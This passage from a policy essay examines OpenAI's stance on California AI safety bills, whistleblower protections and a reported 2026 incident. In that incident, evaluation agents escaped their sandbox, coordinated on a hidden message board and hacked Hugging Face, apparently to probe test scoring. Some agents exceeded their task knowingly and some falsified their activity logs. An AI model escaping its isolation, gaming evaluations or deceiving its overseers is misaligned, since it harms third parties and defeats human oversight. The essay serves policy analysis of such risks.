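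Lehane conceded that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, but did not say which ones. He said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". Wiener had said much the same in 2024, when he answered Kwon by pointing to Congress's failure to act.

The four endorsements are weaker evidence of a change than OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, which apply to its own frontier models, and its request in August that California strengthen SB 53. The duties in AB 1405 fall on auditors and those in AB 1864 on DNA manufacturers, while SB 813, as Lehane described it, would create a system of assessors without requiring anyone to use it. SB 1119 would bind OpenAI directly, but child safety is the kind of specific subject that Kwon had already been willing to leave to states.

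### A principle or a convenient reason

OpenAI's preference for national rules did not change from 2024 to 2026. Kwon expressed it in 2024, Lehane repeated it in both of his 2025 submissions, and he still called for mandatory federal requirements while endorsing state bills in 2026. The company probably did want one set of rules, if only because one set is cheaper to follow. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the September post as a reversal, which it was compared with the voluntary partnership of March 2025.

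A sincere supporter of national rules could also have had good reasons to change position on state laws. By the summer of 2026, Congress had not passed a binding safety law for frontier models, and three states had adopted similar laws. Someone who had feared fifty conflicting laws could reasonably have decided that the risk was smaller than it had seemed.

OpenAI's actions in 2025 are harder to reconcile with Kwon's argument. If the company had opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal regulation, the loss of the executive order should have led it to ask for new federal duties or accept state ones more readily. Instead, it asked for a voluntary federal partnership with protection from state laws, and then for an exemption from California's rules. If both requests had succeeded, OpenAI could have avoided state safety rules for frontier models without taking on federal ones.

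If the Trump administration was so hostile to regulation that asking for mandatory federal rules would have been pointless, that might explain why OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership. It would not explain why the company also wanted to be free of the state laws that could have filled the gap.

OpenAI's preference for uniform rules appears genuine, but in 2024 and 2025 the company used it to argue against binding state rules without seeking binding federal ones. In 2026 it began to ask for both. This record does not show what Kwon believed when he wrote his letter, and he may have expected Congress to do more than it did.

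A federal bill that overrode the state laws would make OpenAI's priorities clearer. If the bill were weaker than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, OpenAI would have to choose between uniform rules and strict ones. A suitable test of the bill, suggested by Newsom's signing message, is whether its standards "maintain or exceed" California's protections.

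## What former insiders can show

Most of the case against OpenAI rests on documents that anyone can read, such as its promises, its letters to officials and the texts of the bills. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked there, Saunders in safety research and Kokotajlo on the policy staff. They made three kinds of claim:

- What they saw: for example, the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.
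- What they concluded about the company: that nobody should trust OpenAI to develop AI safely without legal duties.
- What they concluded about its lobbying: that its complaints about SB 1047 did not seem to be in good faith.

A former employee is a good witness to events he took part in. His opinion of the company's character also has some value because he watched it make many decisions, though colleagues who saw the same decisions may disagree. But he has no special knowledge of why the company opposed a bill unless he worked with the people who chose to oppose it.

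### The five grounds for distrust

The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* gives five reasons to distrust OpenAI, but the two former employees who wrote it had first-hand knowledge of only some of them.

They knew most about the exit agreements, because OpenAI had asked both of them to give up the right to criticise it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement, wrote that it applied for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. According to a passage of Piper's that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. Todor Markov, a former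 researcher, later stated in a court filing that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the practice. Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not comment directly on these claims. Whatever Altman knew, the agreements are a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, because a company that can silence former employees is more likely to get away with breaking its word.

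The complaint about India is that GPT-4 went into use there too early, in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures. Kokotajlo had said in June 2024 that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. He was almost certainly describing the same episode, and later testimony supports him. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told a court in May 2026 that GPT-4 had run in India before an internal safety board reviewed it, although she did not think the risk was huge, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. TechCrunch also described the deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman briefly in 2023. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported what seems to be a separate incident, in which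 former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Of the five grounds, the India complaint bears most directly on voluntary promises, because a model reached users without going through a safety procedure that no law enforced.

The Bing chatbot is the letter's weakest reason for distrusting OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had supplied the technology for a chatbot that threatened and tried to manipulate users, and linked to articles in Time and The New York Times. They claimed no inside knowledge of what went wrong, and Microsoft ran the product. OpenAI did not address the point in its reply. The incident shows that a model can behave in ways its makers did not intend, which is a good argument for testing but little reason to think that OpenAI would break a promise.

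On security, the two men cited a "major security breach" and the dismissal of a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices". They linked to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former Superalignment team member whom Platformer described as "reportedly fired for leaking". Both reasons could have contributed to his dismissal. A month later, Saunders gave a Senate subcommittee stronger evidence from his own experience. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. But he gave no dates, and he left only seven months after OpenAI promised the White House it would protect unreleased models, so his testimony does not establish that the company broke that promise. OpenAI later said it had invested in safeguards against insider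 threats.

The last ground for distrust is the departure of safety leaders. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left by August 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team, but some of its members moved to similar projects elsewhere in the company. It also set up a safety committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Leike's statement supports distrust because he had run the work he said the company was neglecting. The headcount is weaker evidence because Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left and thought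 people were "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

Campbell and Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. An advisory jury found for OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not mean their testimony was false, because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), not whether it followed its safety procedures.

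Neither woman was a neutral witness. Murati runs a rival AI company. Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify, and she had joined Saunders and Kokotajlo in a court brief against OpenAI the year before. But Campbell also said things that helped OpenAI, which makes her account of the missed review easier to believe. Besides playing down the risk in India, she agreed under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the company Musk founded.

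### How credible the signatories are

Saunders and Kokotajlo had a financial reason to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's original exit agreement, former employees who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. That risk makes what they said in the first half of 2024 more credible, but it adds less to the credibility of their August letter, because by then OpenAI had said it was dropping the harshest terms.

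Equity can also make criticism costly. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. If Saunders and Kokotajlo still held equity, they too stood to lose money from anything that damaged the company, but they did not say in their letter whether they held any.

In April 2025, both men were among 12 former employees who asked the court to consider their brief in Musk's case. In it, they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and pointed out that some of the 12 now worked at Anthropic, as Markov did. A competitor's employee may benefit when OpenAI looks bad, so readers should know about such ties. But the brief came almost eight months after the letter, so it is poor evidence that the two men were acting for a rival when they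 wrote the letter.

Both men already took the dangers of AI seriously when they joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo believed the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. Saunders told the Senate that someone could plausibly build AGI within three years. People who expect AGI soon will probably object more strongly to a rushed release than people who see only a flawed product. These beliefs don't affect what an exit agreement contained or whether engineers could have stolen a model. They matter more for the conclusion that OpenAI could not be trusted, because that conclusion depends on how much caution the technology needs.

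Saunders was fairer to his former employer in his Senate testimony than in the letter. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, although he said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigor. He also said the pressure to develop AI quickly affected the whole industry. This fairness makes him more credible, but if every company faces the same pressure, his evidence is a reason to regulate all of them rather than to trust OpenAI less than its competitors.

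Neither man was well placed to know why OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Saunders resigned eight days after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. Kokotajlo left in April, about four months before Jason Kwon sent OpenAI's opposition letter. He also told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes after the board fired and rehired Altman in 2023, though it felt to him as if Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were "consolidating power".

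Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on which research the company considered fit to publish. If he was right, the company's lobbyists also influenced what lawmakers could learn from its research, which would be a serious problem for any system based on voluntary disclosure.

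But the article gives no example of a paper that OpenAI held back or changed, and the remark is about research, not SB 1047. OpenAI's spokesperson did not address it specifically and said only that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial. The company had given The New York Times almost the same statement in June about different complaints. Kokotajlo's remark is therefore a reason to ask how OpenAI decided what to publish, but it does not show why the company opposed the bill.

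Other insiders shared some of the two men's concerns, including the roughly 120 current and former AI company employees who backed SB 1047 in September 2024. This makes it less likely that the letter came purely from personal grievance, but the two men still lacked knowledge of OpenAI's lobbying.

### The right to warn

Saunders and Kokotajlo raised whistleblower protection in their letter before they listed any of OpenAI's failings. SB 1047's design supports that emphasis. The bill did not provide for state inspectors inside AI companies, so the Attorney General would have relied mainly on the developer's own reports and on an auditor the developer hired. An employee could have revealed what both missed or left out. Such disclosures mattered more after the August amendments, because someone had to tell the Attorney General when a threat was imminent.

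The two men had already asked the companies themselves for protection in the open letter *A Right to Warn*, which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published on June 4, 2024. The signatories wanted companies to allow criticism, provide an anonymous channel for reports, and promise not to punish critics by interfering with their vested financial benefits. They accepted that employees should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but wanted to keep the freedom to go public until then.

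Platformer thought the letter contained few specifics and would disappoint readers who wanted "jaw-dropping allegations." It suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain this. This is plausible but hard to test, because people with little to reveal would have written much the same letter. OpenAI had by then created a hotline where employees could raise concerns anonymously. This partly met the principle of anonymous reporting, but a company hotline does not give employees a protected route to a regulator.

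### The whistleblower clause in SB 1047

In June 2024, the whistleblower clause would have protected only employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Wiener's promise to expand it. By the final vote, the clause also protected employees who went to the Labor Commissioner, and it covered reports of a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Wiener made these changes the same summer he weakened the state's power to punish companies.

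The final bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. These people could report that a developer was violating its safety duties, or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could publish a complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if doing so served the public interest.

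Developers would also have needed an internal process for anonymous reports. They would have had to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who were not implicated.

The National Law Review called the clause a notable step toward what the signatories of the June letter wanted. It fell short of their principles on public criticism, since it protected reports to two state offices but created no right to speak to the press. Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted this limit in August, when they praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials. The clause would not have covered their own letter, which went to elected leaders and the press, but they needed less protection for it because it disclosed no secrets.

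The clause would have helped less with the five incidents than the letter might suggest. In June 2024, the committee's staff wrote that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. An employee worried about GPT-4 in India therefore could not have reported a breach of the bill's safety duties. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a similar disaster, and Campbell's testimony suggests that it did not.

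If the model had been large enough for the bill to cover, an employee could have reported the skipped review as a violation, because the bill required developers to follow their safety and security protocols as written. An employee could also have reported weak protection against theft. OpenAI could not have used an exit agreement to stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but the bill did not prohibit agreements against criticising the company in public.

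### The narrower protection in SB 53

SB 53 protects fewer people than the SB 1047 clause but gives them some rights that the clause did not spell out. The comparison below uses the text of the law on FindLaw and the definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
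| Dangers they can report | An unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage |
| Violations they can report | Breaches of the bill's safety duties | Breaches of SB 53's rules for developers |
| Who can receive a report | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
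| Anonymous internal process | All developers of covered models | Large frontier developers only |
| Help in court | Temporary court orders | Temporary court orders, legal fees, and a heavier burden of proof on the employer |

Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that the company's unlawful conduct probably contributed to the action taken against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

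An investigation by the San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025 narrowed the definition of who qualifies for protection. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and employees in any role. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Wiener said he could not recall details of the changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

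The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the change "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said the protections had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the law unfairly. He also said the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private".

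Gandhi's concern would be more persuasive if SB 53 let employees take secrets to the press. It protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, so the risk to trade secrets is smaller. A false complaint could still waste a company's time and money, but the narrower definition also excludes honest employees because of the jobs they hold.

The Public Press overstated one problem when its comparison of whistleblower laws listed SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a covered employee can report a danger before anyone has been hurt. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which helps determine which employees qualify, not which dangers they can report. When its reporter asked Wiener, he said he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm,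 and the law's text supports him.

Rosenberg's related objection is partly right. She said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so the whistleblower does not have to prove the amount of damage in advance. But an employee who fears an accident that might kill 20 people cannot rely on the catastrophic risk provision.

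California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside safety roles who report violations of SB 53. But SB 53 does not protect them for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, which is the gap the June 2024 signatories had complained about. Saunders would probably have qualified for SB 53's protection, because his job was to find ways of controlling advanced AI. It is less clear whether Kokotajlo would have qualified, because he worked on policy. An engineer on an unrelated team who found the security weaknesses Saunders described might not have qualified.

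Laws for the aviation, car and rail industries protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, according to the Public Press. New York's RAISE Act instead relies on an existing state law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That protection doesn't depend on an employee's job title.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI used. The Public Press pointed out that the law does not mention companies taking back equity. It does prohibit contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, and a court could decide that a threat to someone's vested equity has that effect. But like the clause in SB 1047, the section does not mention former employees, so a court might have to decide whether it protects a safety researcher who contacts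 the Attorney General only after leaving.

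## Oversight of a developer's own systems

AI safety rules deal with two dangers. An outsider may misuse a model, for example by asking it for help with a weapon. Something may also go wrong inside the company that built it, such as a model escaping from a test or staff ignoring a warning. Misuse mostly becomes possible once the company releases the model, but internal problems can start months earlier, when nobody else knows the model exists.

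The precautions differ too. A developer can limit misuse by filtering requests, checking who its customers are, and holding back a model that would help attackers too much. These measures offer little protection from a model still in testing, especially if staff have switched off the filters to find out what it can do. The developer then depends on isolating the model, monitoring it, and having someone ready to stop the test. Outsiders depend on the company or its employees to tell them when those precautions fail.

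The critical harms defined in SB 1047 included both attacks that a model might help a person carry out and serious crimes that a model might commit with little supervision. Some of the bill's duties for developers applied before training began.

### How the two letters described the danger

In OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, Jason Kwon named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear critical harms, and he treated them as matters of national security. He left out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a poorly supervised model, which the bill also listed. These omissions suited his case for federal rules, because it is harder to argue that only the federal government can ask whether a San Francisco company has isolated its test computers properly.

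In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo also warned of models helping with biological weapons, which is misuse, and of "unprecedented cyberattacks", which a person or a model itself could carry out. But they devoted more of the letter to OpenAI's own conduct, such as skipped safety procedures, weak security and pressure on departing staff to keep quiet.

Neither letter mentions loss of control, the usual term for developers no longer being able to direct or stop an AI system. Saunders and Kokotajlo came closer by quoting the departing head of OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people and by citing the open letter *A Right to Warn*, which lists "loss of control of autonomous AI systems" among the risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that passage in June 2024. A year later, according to Senator Scott Wiener's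 office, the experts Governor Newsom had convened named weapons risks and loss of control as separate concerns and found that the evidence for both had grown.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one of them. In July, the company tested the hacking ability of that model and others, including GPT-5.6 Sol. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

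The test ran many agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone. They were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They gained high-level access to several of them and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks with no possible solution and were looking for a way to cheat. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the aim as stealing the answers to the test, but Wijk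 and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, then took part anyway.

OpenAI had several warnings. The dates below come from its own account, except for the June 27 alert, which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

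| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
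| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI wrote that the people who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

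Rules about who may use a released model, and for what, would have made no difference, because no customer misused a model and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. The incident most closely resembled the danger that Kwon had left out of his letter.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity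 incident involving an AI company reportable".

The text of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

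Snow was right about the first three, which depend on harm that has already happened. The attack injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The fourth kind is less clear. It requires no injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text does not go that far, because OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. A lawyer could argue that this was deception of the fourth kind. The state could answer that the falsification was small in scale, that it was meant to fool an automated scorer, and that neither fact demonstrates a greater risk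 of catastrophe. Snow spoke sixteen days before the findings came out, so his statement does not settle the question.

A report under SB 53 might have provided little new information. It would have been due by August 4, fifteen days after July 20, when OpenAI connected its models to the breach. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its involvement two weeks before that deadline. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public or to Hugging Face.

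SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The incident reports it requires are much narrower. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

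### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener told Mission Local he believed the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047" and said the bill could have applied in several ways. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his vetoed bill was right, but his claim is easy to check against the enrolled text.

The bill's duties applied only to covered models, those above its thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs. OpenAI describes the research model only as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts already put recent OpenAI models above 10^26 operations, so a leading model from mid-2026 very probably was too. Whether its training cost more than $100 million is less certain, because the price of computing tends to fall. If OpenAI had built the research model by fine-tuning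 an existing covered model, the bill's lower thresholds for fine-tuning would have applied. The definition depends only on training, so the model could have been covered even though OpenAI never meant to release it.

The next question is whether this was an "artificial intelligence safety incident". The California Legislature defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means. Two of them fit the case: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack a test target, not a real company, and the test's isolation had failed.

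The requirement of increased risk is harder to meet. The attack fell far short of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI could also have argued that the attack revealed a danger without increasing it, since the models were no more capable afterward.

Both points have good replies. The bill required only a greater risk of critical harm, not the harm itself. The attack was also a smaller version of a harm the bill listed, serious crime by a poorly supervised model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that people would likely call the same intrusion by a foreign state a dangerous act of cyber-espionage, and that it would likely break federal law against hacking. During the attack, hundreds of agents also held stolen credentials and high-level access to another company's systems, which created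 new opportunities for damage.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents could take dangerous actions that no human had directed. One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. These remarks are not enough to answer the legal question, because a warning shot can be evidence of an existing risk. But the Legislature instructed courts to construe the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, and on that reading the attack was more likely than not a safety incident.

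### When the 72 hours would have started

SB 1047 would have required a developer to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of having enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill did not exempt incidents during evaluations. If the 72 hours began on July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report, and it disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. In that case, the bill would have made a report to the Attorney General mandatory, but it would not have made the incident public sooner.

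An earlier starting date would have made a larger difference. If the period had started with the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. If it had started with the late May observations, the report would have been due around the start of June.

Those events probably did not qualify. At that stage OpenAI's staff knew of agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which falls well short of a demonstrable increase in the risk of mass casualties. The on-call staff did not think the alert was serious enough to stop the evaluation, so they would probably not have reported it to the state. A court might later have judged them by what a reasonable person would have believed, but the developer would always have decided first whether it had something to report.

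Even a prompt report would not have stopped the tests, because the bill did not make reporting trigger an automatic pause. The Attorney General could have asked questions, demanded the full safety and security protocol, or gone to court.

### Audits, shutdown and the testing exemption

The bill's audit requirement would have taken effect on January 1, 2026, six months before the attack. Because developers would have had to hire an auditor only once a year, OpenAI might not have had its first report by July. California would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for the audits. Until then, auditors would have followed their profession's best practices.

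An auditor would have assessed OpenAI's internal controls and whether the company had followed its own protocol. A well-timed audit could have exposed the failure to pass on what one team saw in May. The bill did not require an auditor to inspect the test systems for technical flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode was fairly cautious, telling Mission Local that with SB 1047 in place, "we could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits".

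The shutdown requirement would probably have helped less than people tend to think, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents but for weeks did not realise that it needed to. It began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, once it understood what was happening, and later quarantined the research model.

SB 1047 also exempted some testing, which is the best argument against Wiener. Developers had to assess a model for critical harm, add safeguards and refrain from using it if the risk was unreasonable, but these duties applied only before they used it for something other than training or "reasonable evaluation". They might never have applied to a research model that OpenAI only trained and tested. The state could have argued that a hacking test with the filters off and weak isolation was not a reasonable evaluation, but the bill did not define the term.

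Other duties had no such exemption. Before training began, OpenAI would have needed a published protocol for managing risks throughout the model's life, and would have had to follow it as written. It would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Wiener was therefore right if "covered" means that legal duties applied to these models while OpenAI was still testing them. He was probably also right that the attack was reportable. The claim that the bill would have prevented the attack has much less support. A former OpenAI employee made a more modest claim to Mission Local, estimating that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

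Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress from California who called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in 2024, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said regulation would work better at the federal level and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blamed for the incident. A spokesperson for Newsom answered criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

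### OpenAI's request of August 2026

OpenAI asked for such an update on August 21, 2026, two years to the day after Kwon's letter. In a LinkedIn post that Chen quoted, its global affairs team said SB 53 should require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". The team defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls. Lehane wrote on September 9 that OpenAI had also advocated in California for requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems their models had broken into.

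| Subject | OpenAI's requests in 2026 | SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training and evaluation | Protocol, security and reporting duties from training onward; risk assessment before wider use |
| Monitoring | An explicit duty to monitor models | No explicit duty; the developer's protocol and reasonable care |
| Harm | Compromise of another organisation's confidential information | Mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or similar |
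| Cybersecurity | Stop models from getting around internal controls | Stop unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe changes to models |
| Notice | The affected organisation, promptly and in writing | The Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Audits, shutdown and damages | Not part of these requests | Required, or available in court |

In the first four rows, OpenAI's version is at least as demanding as SB 1047. It would require a developer to watch for a model stealing one company's files, whereas SB 1047 focused on catastrophes. The cybersecurity clause in OpenAI's version treats the model as a possible intruder, while SB 1047's was mainly about people, including spies and thieves, who might gain access to the model.

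SB 1047 was stronger on who would learn of an incident. Notifying the victim is useful, though the bill did not provide for it. Hugging Face could have protected itself sooner if it had known where the attack came from. But a victim cannot inspect the developer or act for the public. Lehane also supported reporting other serious incidents, but at the federal level.

The 2026 request conflicts most directly with Kwon's view of California's role, because OpenAI was asking the state to regulate models that nobody outside the company could use. The change has limits, since OpenAI wanted to amend a law with far lighter penalties than SB 1047's. It was also asking for rules to prevent the kind of accident it had just had, and it was already paying for better monitoring of its own.

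On August 3, eighteen days before OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks, according to The Next Web. When OpenAI published its post, the Legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Calvin welcomed the request anyway. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear this from OpenAI.

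### The outside investigation and the state's lawsuit

The public knows as much as it does about the attack because OpenAI published a technical report and gave Wijk and colleagues access. They spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

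The terms of the visit left out most questions about OpenAI's own conduct. The company set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from July 7 or later. The terms also excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The June 27 alert fell within the dates, but the researchers had not agreed to judge how staff responded to it. Calvin told Mission Local that the report "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

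OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the researchers said that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They wrote that this concern influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An auditor under SB 1047 would also have depended on the developer for its fee, but the law would have set the subject of the audit, entitled the auditor to unredacted material and required publication of a redacted report.

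California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He did not need the company's consent, and a subpoena can demand the records that Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine, such as those showing who knew what in May and June.

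In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the lack of safeguards led to the attack. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large.

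Even without SB 1047, California could thus sue OpenAI over a model in testing. But nuisance and deception are general claims that lawyers developed for other industries, and Bonta brought them four months after the attack. SB 1047 would have given him a published protocol to compare with what OpenAI did, and possibly an auditor's report. OpenAI would also have known more clearly in advance what the state expected. Bonta's allegations remain unproven.

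## Whether the opposition was in good faith

Critics of a company's lobbying can make several different charges, and some are much harder to prove than others:

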